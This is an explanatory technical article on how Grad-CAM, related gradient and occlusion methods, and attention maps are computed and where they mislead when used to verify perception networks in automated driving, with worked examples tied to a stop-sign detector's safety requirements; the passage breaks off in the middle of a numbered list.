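# Grad-CAM and attention maps in the development and verification of automated driving systems

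## What is a heatmap explanation, and what is a safety requirement?

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on a neural network's input that shows how much each region seems to have mattered to one of the network's outputs. Automated driving systems depend on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted on example data instead of from written rules. Engineers often lay heatmaps over camera images to inspect what a network has learned. The two most common sources of heatmaps are Grad-CAM and attention maps. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses how sensitive an output is to values inside the network. An attention map shows the weights that one type of layer uses to mix information from different parts of the input.

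*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, gives the usual reasons for wanting explanation tools. Developers need some view into a model to debug it, and regulators need one to audit and certify it. Developers can tolerate much more error than regulators, so a hint that speeds up debugging may be too unreliable to help someone decide whether to approve a vehicle.

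### From camera image to planned motion

The traditional driving system is a chain of separate modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five. Sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects, lanes and other road features in the data. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning chooses a trajectory, and control follows it using the steering, throttle and brakes.

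Perception passes on very little of what the camera recorded, typically a box around each object and a class label. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a ball on the road, which later modules can respond to only if the perception engineers had already included "ball" among the detectable objects. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The advantage is that engineers can inspect the list of objects passed between the modules to find where a fault began.

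An end-to-end system merges these steps into one learned mapping from sensor data to driving. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that steered a research vehicle. It used a single hidden layer of 29 units to turn a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and laser range data into a steering direction. The term now also covers more complex systems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep internal representations of objects and maps, which their designers train to serve the final plan. One recent type is the vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and text and produces a trajectory, often with a written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes one such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which takes images from several cameras, the vehicle's own recent motion and a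 text prompt. It first writes out a chain of causes for its driving decision. A second component then refines random noise, step by step, into acceleration and curvature values, which give the future path.

Companies disagree about how far to merge. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company, which operates driverless taxis, trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against systems without such checks because nobody can easily tell how they reach a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since strict safety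 standards favour its long head start, but the engineering point is valid regardless. An engineer can check a list of objects to see whether the system registered a stop sign. If the system outputs only a path, a heatmap is one of the few ways left to find out. Even an object list doesn't show what in the image led the detector to report a sign.

### Feature maps, scores and gradients

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, each layer slides a set of small filters across the grid and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces another grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers respond to combinations, such as a red shape with straight sides. The feature maps also become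 coarser in later layers. An image of 640 by 640 pixels may be reduced to feature maps of 20 by 20 cells, where each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels across. This limits how fine any heatmap from that layer can be.

The last layers combine the feature maps into output scores. For each candidate box in the image, a traffic sign detector computes a score for every class of sign, and it reports a stop sign where the stop sign score is high enough.

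A gradient measures how fast a score changes when one value inside the network changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising one cell of a feature map from 1.00 to 1.01 lifts the stop-sign score from 5.00 to 5.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that cell is 3. Software computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training to adjust the weights. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to decide how much that map counts in the heatmap. Gradients describe only small changes, so they may not indicate how the score will respond to a large one, such as a branch covering the whole sign.

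### Faithful and plausible heatmaps

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is about language models, but its vocabulary applies equally well to driving. They treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. Researchers can test this claim, for instance by erasing the supposedly important parts to see whether the decision changes. The claim depends on the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg note without endorsing. A detector would violate this assumption if it responded to a red octagon and white lettering only when both were present.

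Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

Suppose that every training image with a stop sign also shows a thick white line across the road. The network could learn to detect the line, a shortcut that works as long as the two appear together. If the score for a detection came from the line, a heatmap that highlights the line would be faithful, even though it looks like a mistake. It would also be much more useful than one that highlights the sign, because it shows the engineer that the detector may miss a sign where the paint has worn away. The heatmap that highlights the sign would be unfaithful, but an engineer who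 judged heatmaps by how sensible they looked would choose it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to check an explanation would not have needed it. Explanations can also help people work better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, so they call for measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. For a driving network, this could mean that a method is faithful enough for large, nearby signs but unreliable for distant ones a few pixels wide.

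### A stop-sign detector and its requirements

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a component must do, in which conditions and how reliably, for the vehicle to be acceptably safe. In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, to a network that finds traffic signs in video frames. Software first evens out the lighting and removes noise, and may reject unusable frames. The network then draws boxes around signs and labels them. Its output updates a database of objects around the vehicle, which a decision component uses to choose what the vehicle does.

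The requirements start from the vehicle and work inwards. Safety analysts decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and from the number of signs the vehicle should meet they derive an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, they then work out how many of those frames must contain a detection. Speed and worst-case braking determine the distance. Three safety requirements result:

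- **SR1:** the component must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the component must not report a stop sign where there is none. The wording attaches a probability of "> 99% per frame", which presumably means a correct non-detection in more than 99% of such frames. False alarms matter because a car that brakes for no reason invites a rear-end collision.
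- **SR3:** the detected position must lie within 1.2 metres of the true one.

A detector can reach the 95% in SR1 and still miss a sign entirely. At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames a second. If the misses are scattered, 5% is eight or nine frames per sign, which does little harm. But a detector that found nineteen signs in every frame and missed the twentieth all the way to the junction would also reach 95%. Misses in successive frames of one sign are likely to share a cause, such as an odd background or a hidden corner, and the percentage alone does not reveal it.

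Engineers cannot build or test a network directly against safety requirements stated in metres of road, so Hawkins translates them into machine learning requirements. Under MLR1, the mean average precision in detecting a stop sign must be at least 0.90.

Mean average precision combines three things: how many real signs the detector finds (recall), how many of its reports are correct (precision), and how well its boxes fit. The fit is the intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10, share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, which gives 0.6. A report counts as correct if its class is right and the overlap passes a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluator then ranks all reports by the detector's confidence and goes down the list. Each time a real sign turns up, the evaluator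 notes the precision so far, $P_i$, and enters zero for every sign that never turns up. For $N$ real signs,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i .$$

Suppose there are four real signs and five reports, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The precisions at the correct reports are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed sign counts as zero, so the average precision is 0.69. The *mean* average precision is the average precision averaged over all classes of sign. If stop signs are the only class, the two figures are the same. Some benchmarks also smooth the precision values or average over several overlap thresholds. Hawkins doesn't specify a threshold for MLR1, so the meaning of 0.90 is partly unclear.

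The gap between MLR1 and SR1 is wider. A detector that found 90% of the signs in the test frames and raised no false alarms would score exactly 0.90. It would pass MLR1 but fail SR1's 95% requirement on the same frames. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) had already warned in the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that relying heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

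MLR2 extends the same precision to difficult conditions. The detector must hold it across these ranges:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

Together, the ranges give 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur. The ranges come from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work.

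### Development, verification and validation

Development means making the model. In Hawkins's example, the developers start with about 52,000 images of German roads with 43 classes of sign, remove signs not found on British roads, and add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images. They train many candidate models, compare them on internal test data, and select one. Verification checks the selected model against MLR1 and MLR2. Validation checks that the safety requirements hold after the model is integrated into the wider system. The term can confuse newcomers because machine learning engineers also use "validation set" for data with which they compare models during development.

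Verification needs its own data, collected by people who took no part in development. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the verification images are likely to make the model work on those particular images instead of solving the general problem. Likewise, if a team adjusts a model until its heatmaps on a familiar set of images look right, those images can no longer serve as an independent check.

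The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In ISO's standard on the subject, *Systems and software engineering*, an assurance case consists of a top-level claim, the argument for it, the evidence, and explicit assumptions. For the stop-sign detector, one claim is that the model meets MLR2, the evidence is a set of test results, and one assumption is that the vehicle's camera produces images like those in the tests.

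In the example, fog worried the engineers most, given the vehicle's sensors, so they added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and looked for the level at which the model failed. The selected model kept its mean average precision at 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. If fog on the intended roads is thicker than that, one remedy Hawkins mentions is to restrict the system to thinner fog.

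Suppose an engineer takes one of the hazy frames in which the model found the stop sign, computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the stop-sign score, and sees that the bright area is centred on the sign. The test counted hits and misses over many frames, so a model that detected white lines instead of signs would have scored the same if every sign in the verification images stood beside a line. What does the heatmap add to the test result?

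## How does Grad-CAM produce a heatmap from a driving network?

The test result for the hazy frame shows that the detector found the stop sign. The heatmap adds an estimate of which parts of the image raised the stop-sign score. The quality of that estimate depends on Grad-CAM's arithmetic, which score the engineer chooses to explain, and which layer of the network they use.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

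Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for image classifiers with a particular ending. In such a classifier, the last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and the network reduces each of them to its average value, a step known as global average pooling. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

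Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Both sides sum the same terms in a different order. On the right, the bracket gives one number per cell, and the score is the average of these numbers. Arranged as a grid, they form the CAM heatmap, which therefore breaks the score down exactly by location.

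A network without this ending has to be rebuilt and retrained before CAM can explain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, report what that cost for VGG-16, a standard image classifier: its error rate rose from 30.4% to 33.4%. They wanted heatmaps from networks as they stood, so they replaced the trained weight $w_k^c$ with one computed from gradients. The procedure has five steps:

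1. Choose a score $y^c$ and a convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues take the score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one. A probability is less suitable because it can rise merely when a rival class's score falls.
2. Run the image through the network, then compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in the layer.
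3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and set negative values to zero.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

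where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One responds to red shapes and has an average gradient of 1.5 for the stop-sign score. The other responds to white lines and has an average gradient of −0.5. The weighted sum might be

$$1.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-1.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

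After ReLU, the top-left cell is bright, the bottom-right cell is faint, and the others are dark.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. They found that heatmaps sometimes spread beyond the object without this step. But a safety engineer may want to know what lowered a score, and can compute a second heatmap for $-y^c$ to see those regions. In the example, the −1.5 marks a place where white lines lowered the stop sign score, which could help explain a weak detection.

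Software usually also rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is 1. A barely detected sign then gets as bright a heatmap as an obvious one, so colours cannot be compared between frames.

### When averaging misleads

In a network with the CAM ending, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. Other networks can weight the same feature differently in different places. Red shapes beside the road usually belong to signs, for instance, while red shapes in the lane ahead are often brake lights. Take one feature map and its gradients:

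$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the top-left cell a value of 0.5 × 4 = +2. But if the score is a linear function of these cells, that cell contributed −1 × 4 = −4, so the heatmap's only bright spot is the one cell that lowered the score. The other three cells contributed nothing because their activations are zero, but their positive gradients made the average positive.

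Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example it gives −4, and the cell goes dark after ReLU.

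Their proof covers networks whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. The score is then the sum of each activation times its weight, plus a constant. Each cell's gradient is its weight, so the HiResCAM values add up to the score minus the constant, and the positive cells are exactly those that raised the score. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a paper on driving images, calls this property conservativeness, meaning that the contributions in a heatmap should sum to the score. In the example, Grad-CAM's total is +2, while the true contribution is −4.

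Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer of networks with the CAM ending. Several common classifiers, including the ResNet family, have this ending. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee if more layers with nonlinear steps follow the feature maps. Driving detectors usually have several such layers between their shared feature maps and their final scores, so the proof does not cover their typical heatmaps. The proof also concerns feature-map cells, whose values usually depend on a much larger area of the image than the patch beneath them, so even an exact account of the cells gives only an approximate location in the image.

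People may not notice the fault. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for a network that their proof covers. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap, the less faithful of the two, to be the one focused on the object. They chose Grad-CAM 65% of the time for "person" and 52% for "car", compared with 22% and 38% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were also typically larger and smoother.

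### Objects smaller than one cell

Even a faithful heatmap may be too coarse for distant objects. An object's height in the image, in pixels, is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 60 metres away is

$$\frac{1000 \times 1.7}{60} \approx 28 \text{ pixels}$$

tall. In a layer with a stride of 32, meaning that neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the image, the whole pedestrian is shorter than one cell. Enlarging the heatmap turns the blocky grid into a smooth patch of colour without adding any detail. A bright patch on the pedestrian cannot distinguish the head from the legs, or the person from the kerb beside them.

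Requirement SR1 applies to stop signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 9 pixels wide with the same camera. If the sign is two metres above a white line on the road, the two are only 25 pixels apart in the image. They may share a cell, in which case the heatmap can't show whether the detector relied on the sign or the line.

Shrinking the image before the network processes it removes more detail. *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) applied Grad-CAM to a classifier of people in a Swedish underpass, with frames reduced from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 224 by 224. The same reduction would leave the distant pedestrian about 6 pixels tall.

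An engineer can choose an earlier layer, which has smaller cells but simpler features. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, and found that Grad-CAM separated classes much less well in shallower layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes shallow feature maps as sharper but noisier. Layer-CAM, a variant it discusses, gives each cell its own gradient-based weight, which makes better use of these layers. Many detectors also have fine feature maps for small objects, and at a stride of 8 the pedestrian would span three or four cells.

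Multiplying the Grad-CAM heatmap by a pixel-level map of gradients also adds detail. Selvaraju and colleagues call the product Guided Grad-CAM. It has sharp outlines, but Draelos and Carin point to evidence that it still looks convincing after the network's weights are randomised.

### Which score to differentiate in a driving network

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM so that $y$ could be any output with a gradient. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the class it chose. Driving networks produce boxes, labelled pixels, steering values and trajectories, and the engineer has to choose a single number to use as $y$ for each of these.

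A detector produces a class score and four coordinates for every box. If an engineer applies ordinary Grad-CAM to the "person" score of one box, the heatmap tends to cover everyone in the scene. The averaging step keeps the information that person-like features mattered but loses where they mattered. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solve this by computing a separate heatmap for each detected box. They differentiate that box's class score, or one of its coordinates, and replace the average over the whole feature map with local smoothing:

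$$H^{(p)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big) \odot A^k\Big)$$

Here $Y^{(p)}$ is the chosen number for box $p$, and $\Phi$ blurs the gradients over an area that depends on the object's size. Without the blur, the formula would be HiResCAM applied to one box.

Zhao and Chan measured what share of the heat on objects fell on the wrong ones. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, the share was 77% for Grad-CAM and 35% for ODAM. On CrowdHuman, which contains dense crowds, it was 91% and 57%, although overlapping boxes inflate both figures. In a separate user study on crowd images, people identified which person a heatmap belonged to 14% of the time with Grad-CAM and 94% with ODAM. This difference matters at a busy crossing, where an engineer needs to know why the detector found one particular pedestrian. Heatmaps for the class score tended to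 highlight the middle of an object, while those for the coordinates highlighted its extent, so an engineer investigating SR3, the requirement on position, would learn more from the coordinates.

A segmentation network labels each pixel by scoring it for every class, such as road, car or sky. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) describes Seg-Grad-CAM, which differentiates the sum of one class's scores over a chosen set of pixels. The set may be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. In a test on a network trained on street scenes, the heatmap for "sky" was brightest on a tree, which may help the network locate the sky's edge.

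When Seg-Grad-CAM explains the score of a single pixel, only the weights $\alpha$ depend on that pixel, and the heatmap still adds up feature maps covering the whole image. Vinogradova and colleagues note that the heatmap can therefore extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its score. Anything highlighted outside that field is certainly wrong, and no experiment is needed to show this. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes combining Seg-Grad-CAM with HiResCAM to avoid averaging the gradients. The paper is mainly about medical images, but its test data include street scenes.

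End-to-end networks may output a steering command, which is a continuous number rather than a class. NVIDIA's PilotNet, for example, learned steering angles from human drivers. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes a highlighting method that NVIDIA's engineers developed for PilotNet, separate from Grad-CAM. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) instead follows Grad-CAM's approach and differentiates the steering command itself. The highlighted regions included road lines, vehicles, fences and the edge of the pavement.

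Because of the ReLU, a steering heatmap shows only what pushed the command towards positive values, such as left. A car may drive straight on because a parked van on one side and a kerb on the other have opposite effects on the steering that cancel out, and a single heatmap would show only one of them. To see both, the engineer needs one heatmap for $y$ and another for $-y$. For a planned trajectory, the engineer must first reduce the path to one number, such as the car's sideways position after two seconds. A heatmap for the car's speed at that moment could look quite different.

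*Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows how the heatmap depends on the score used to compute it. From the same kind of driving network, it computes one set of heatmaps for the control outputs and another for the traffic-light prediction. The control heatmaps covered features such as the centre line, the edge of the road or a leading vehicle. The traffic-light heatmaps covered the light, sometimes with its pole. For the paper's proposed network, the heatmap covered the traffic light but missed the red spot. Either a coarse grid or a network that relies on something other than the colour could produce this result, and the heatmap alone can't distinguish between them.

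Many driving networks also use a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the ground around the car as if from above. Grad-CAM applied to a layer in this form gives a heatmap over the ground, which shows roughly where around the car the evidence lay but not which camera pixels it came from. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) instead produces one heatmap for each camera's image. It differentiates the scores of the detected objects with respect to attention weights, which link each candidate object to regions in those images.

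Lidar data are harder to handle because the number and positions of points vary from scan to scan. One common detector, PointPillars, converts the points into a bird's-eye grid that resembles an image. *XC* (2022) computes importance values on this grid for the class score of one predicted box at a time. It uses gradient methods other than Grad-CAM, but it chooses the score the same way as for a camera detector. It also keeps negative values, so an engineer can see which features made the model less confident that an object was a car. Grad-CAM needs only a small change for networks with three-dimensional feature maps. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) averages the gradients over height, width and depth, and warns that the averaging still causes the heatmap to highlight wrong locations.

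Vision transformers have no feature maps in the usual sense. They cut the image into square patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. An image 224 pixels square, cut into 16-pixel patches, gives 196 patch tokens. Many models add a class token, which has no position in the image. To apply Grad-CAM, the engineer drops the class token and arranges the remaining tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The numbers at the same position in every token's list form one feature map. The engineer differentiates the same score as before, either a class score in a classifier or the score of one box in a detector.

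*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of this practice, cautions that the grid is only for display. A transformer's layers mix information among tokens, so a token from a deep layer may hold a good deal of information from elsewhere in the image. The choice of layer can change the heatmap substantially, or even leave it empty. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens leaving the last layer have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero. *TextCAM* (2025) reports that this mixing can also make Grad-CAM's weights less stable in some transformers. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that if the network averages its patch tokens before a linear classifier, the original CAM formula works without any change to the network. The tokens may still contain information from other patches, however.

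### Missed objects

SR1 is about signs that the detector fails to report, which are the hardest cases for Grad-CAM. Every version described so far starts from an output, so if the detector reports no stop sign, there is no box to select and no obvious score to differentiate. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) go further in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, saying that gradient methods can't explain missed objects because they have "no starting point to propagate from".

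Many detectors also compute scores for candidate boxes they don't report, so an engineer can often apply Grad-CAM to a stop sign the detector missed. If the sign's true position is labelled, the engineer can find the candidates that overlap it and differentiate the stop-sign score of one of them, even if that score is only 0.1. But several candidates may overlap the sign, and each can give a different heatmap. It is best to fix a rule in advance, such as taking the candidate with the largest overlap, so that nobody picks the heatmap that looks most sensible. Rescaling the heatmap can also mislead, because it makes the faint evidence behind a score of 0.1 look as bright as the evidence behind a confident detection.

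Some detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain objects and then classifying each region. If the first stage proposed nothing near the sign, the second stage never computed a stop-sign score there. The engineer can insert the true box by hand and differentiate the resulting score, but this shows only how the second stage would have treated the sign. Since the failure occurred in the first stage, it would be better to differentiate that stage's score for whether the location contained any object.

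All these options need someone to have marked the true location. An engineer can therefore examine misses in labelled test data, but a car on the road has no such labels, so it cannot produce a heatmap for a sign it has missed.

### Occlusion maps and their cost

Occlusion methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. They don't need gradients or access to the network's internals, so an engineer can use them on a supplier's detector. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies this approach to classifiers by hiding random parts of the image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* extends RISE to detectors with a method called D-RISE.

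D-RISE starts with a target box and class label. It generates thousands of random masks, usually from a grid of 16 by 16 blocks in which each block has an even chance of being hidden. The detector processes every masked image, and D-RISE scores each candidate box's similarity to the target by multiplying three numbers: the overlap between the boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities, and the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, if it reports one. The highest score becomes the mask's weight. For example, if the best candidate has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.5, the mask's weight is 0.36. The heatmap is the sum of all the masks multiplied by their weights, so the bright regions are those that were visible when the detector still found the target.

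An engineer can also use the true box of an object the detector missed as the target. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack, and the heatmap highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such a case the network had picked up useful features and the failure probably came later, for example when the software removed boxes as duplicates. If the heatmap had highlighted nothing relevant, the network might never have learned the necessary features. These are hypotheses for a developer to check, since neither pattern proves where the fault is.

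The choice of target matters because not every method can explain both an object's class and the position of its box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), a comparison of methods for industrial detectors, finds that RISE and LIME, which both perturb the image, deal mainly with class and can't explain position. D-RISE covers both. For lidar, *OccAM's Laser* (2022) applies occlusion to the point cloud to estimate how much each point influenced the class and position of a detected object.

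The disadvantage of D-RISE is its computing time. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. One run covers all the detections in the image. Zhao and Chan report about three minutes per image for D-RISE on a third detector, compared with 2 milliseconds for each ODAM heatmap. At 70 seconds per frame, D-RISE would take more than three hours to explain the about 170 frames of a single approach to a stop sign. ODAM would take about a third of a second to produce one heatmap of the sign for every frame.

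The extra time D-RISE takes doesn't necessarily produce finer detail. On an image 640 pixels wide, a 16 by 16 mask has blocks 40 pixels across, which is coarser than a layer with a stride of 32. D-RISE shifts the masks at random, which softens the block edges, but hiding a block that size may remove a distant pedestrian along with much of the background. Smaller blocks need more masks for a good estimate, and Petsiuk and colleagues found more speckles in the heatmaps they made with a 30 by 30 grid. Masked images also look unlike ordinary road scenes, so a change in the output may partly reflect the strange input. For a large test set, an engineer could compute gradient heatmaps for every frame and run D-RISE only on the frames in which the detector missed a sign.

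## What does an attention map show?

An attention map shows the weights that a network's attention layers compute for each frame. An engineer only has to save these weights and draw them over the image, without running a backward pass or testing thousands of masked images. The weights help to produce the network's output, whereas Grad-CAM is a separate calculation done afterwards. However, a large weight does not guarantee a large influence on the output, so an attention map is not a direct record of what the network used.

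### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer updates one item with information from others. The items may be image patches, candidate objects or words, and the layer represents each one by lists of numbers. The item being updated has a query. Every item that could supply information has a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The computation has three steps:

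1. Multiply the query and each key number by number, add up the products, and divide by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists. This gives each item a score, and the division keeps the scores from growing with $d$.
2. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each value by its weight and add the results together.

For a query $q$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the weights $\alpha_i$ and the output $o$ are

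$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The attention map displays only the weights $\alpha_i$. Suppose three patches show a stop sign, a white line and the sky, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the map is brightest on the sign. If the patches' values are 0.1, 3 and 0, the sign contributes about 0.07 to the output and the line about 0.73. An engineer who looked at the map would conclude that the network relied on the sign, although more than 90% of the layer's output came from the line.

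Values in a real network are lists of numbers, so the equivalent check multiplies each list by its attention weight and compares the sizes of the results. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this correction, and *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, lists it among the remedies for problems with raw attention weights. The correction still covers only one layer, and a later layer may discard a large contribution or amplify a small one.

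Softmax weights also don't show how well any patch matched. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a frame with no sign can produce as bright a map as a frame with one. Like a class probability, a patch's weight can rise merely because another patch's score fell.

Some driving networks use a sigmoid instead, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so every region can be bright at once. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sigmoid in a network that chooses driving actions from dashboard camera images. This network also weights whole feature maps before it weights locations. Those first weights have no position in the image, so an overlay of the location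 weights shows only the second of the two weighting steps.

### Attention added to a steering network

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early driving network that uses attention. The network shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers, which produce 64 feature maps of 10 by 20 cells. A small learned layer then scores each of the 200 cells, using the cell's features and a memory of earlier frames, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Kim and Canny keep the weighted cells separate, whereas most attention layers would add them together. Keeping them separate preserves their positions and made the steering more accurate. The network outputs the curvature of the path to follow.

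Adding attention caused little or no loss of accuracy. Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving from three sources, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. On the Comma.ai test data, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees with a plain convolutional network. On the other two datasets, the errors were 1.18 to 1.25 degrees with attention and 1.27 without, and 4.15 to 4.19 with attention and 4.12 without.

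The map is less precise than it looks. Each cell corresponds to a square 8 pixels wide, but given the filter sizes and strides, its features can depend on an area up to 61 pixels wide, about three quarters of the height of the shrunken image. A bright cell on a lane marking may therefore contain information about a car next to the marking.

Kim and Canny did not take the raw maps at face value. They point out that the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, so it gives weight to bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers work out that the bushes are not signs. To separate these regions from those that affected the steering, they added a filter:

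1. Scatter 500 points over the image at random, with more of them where the attention weights are high.
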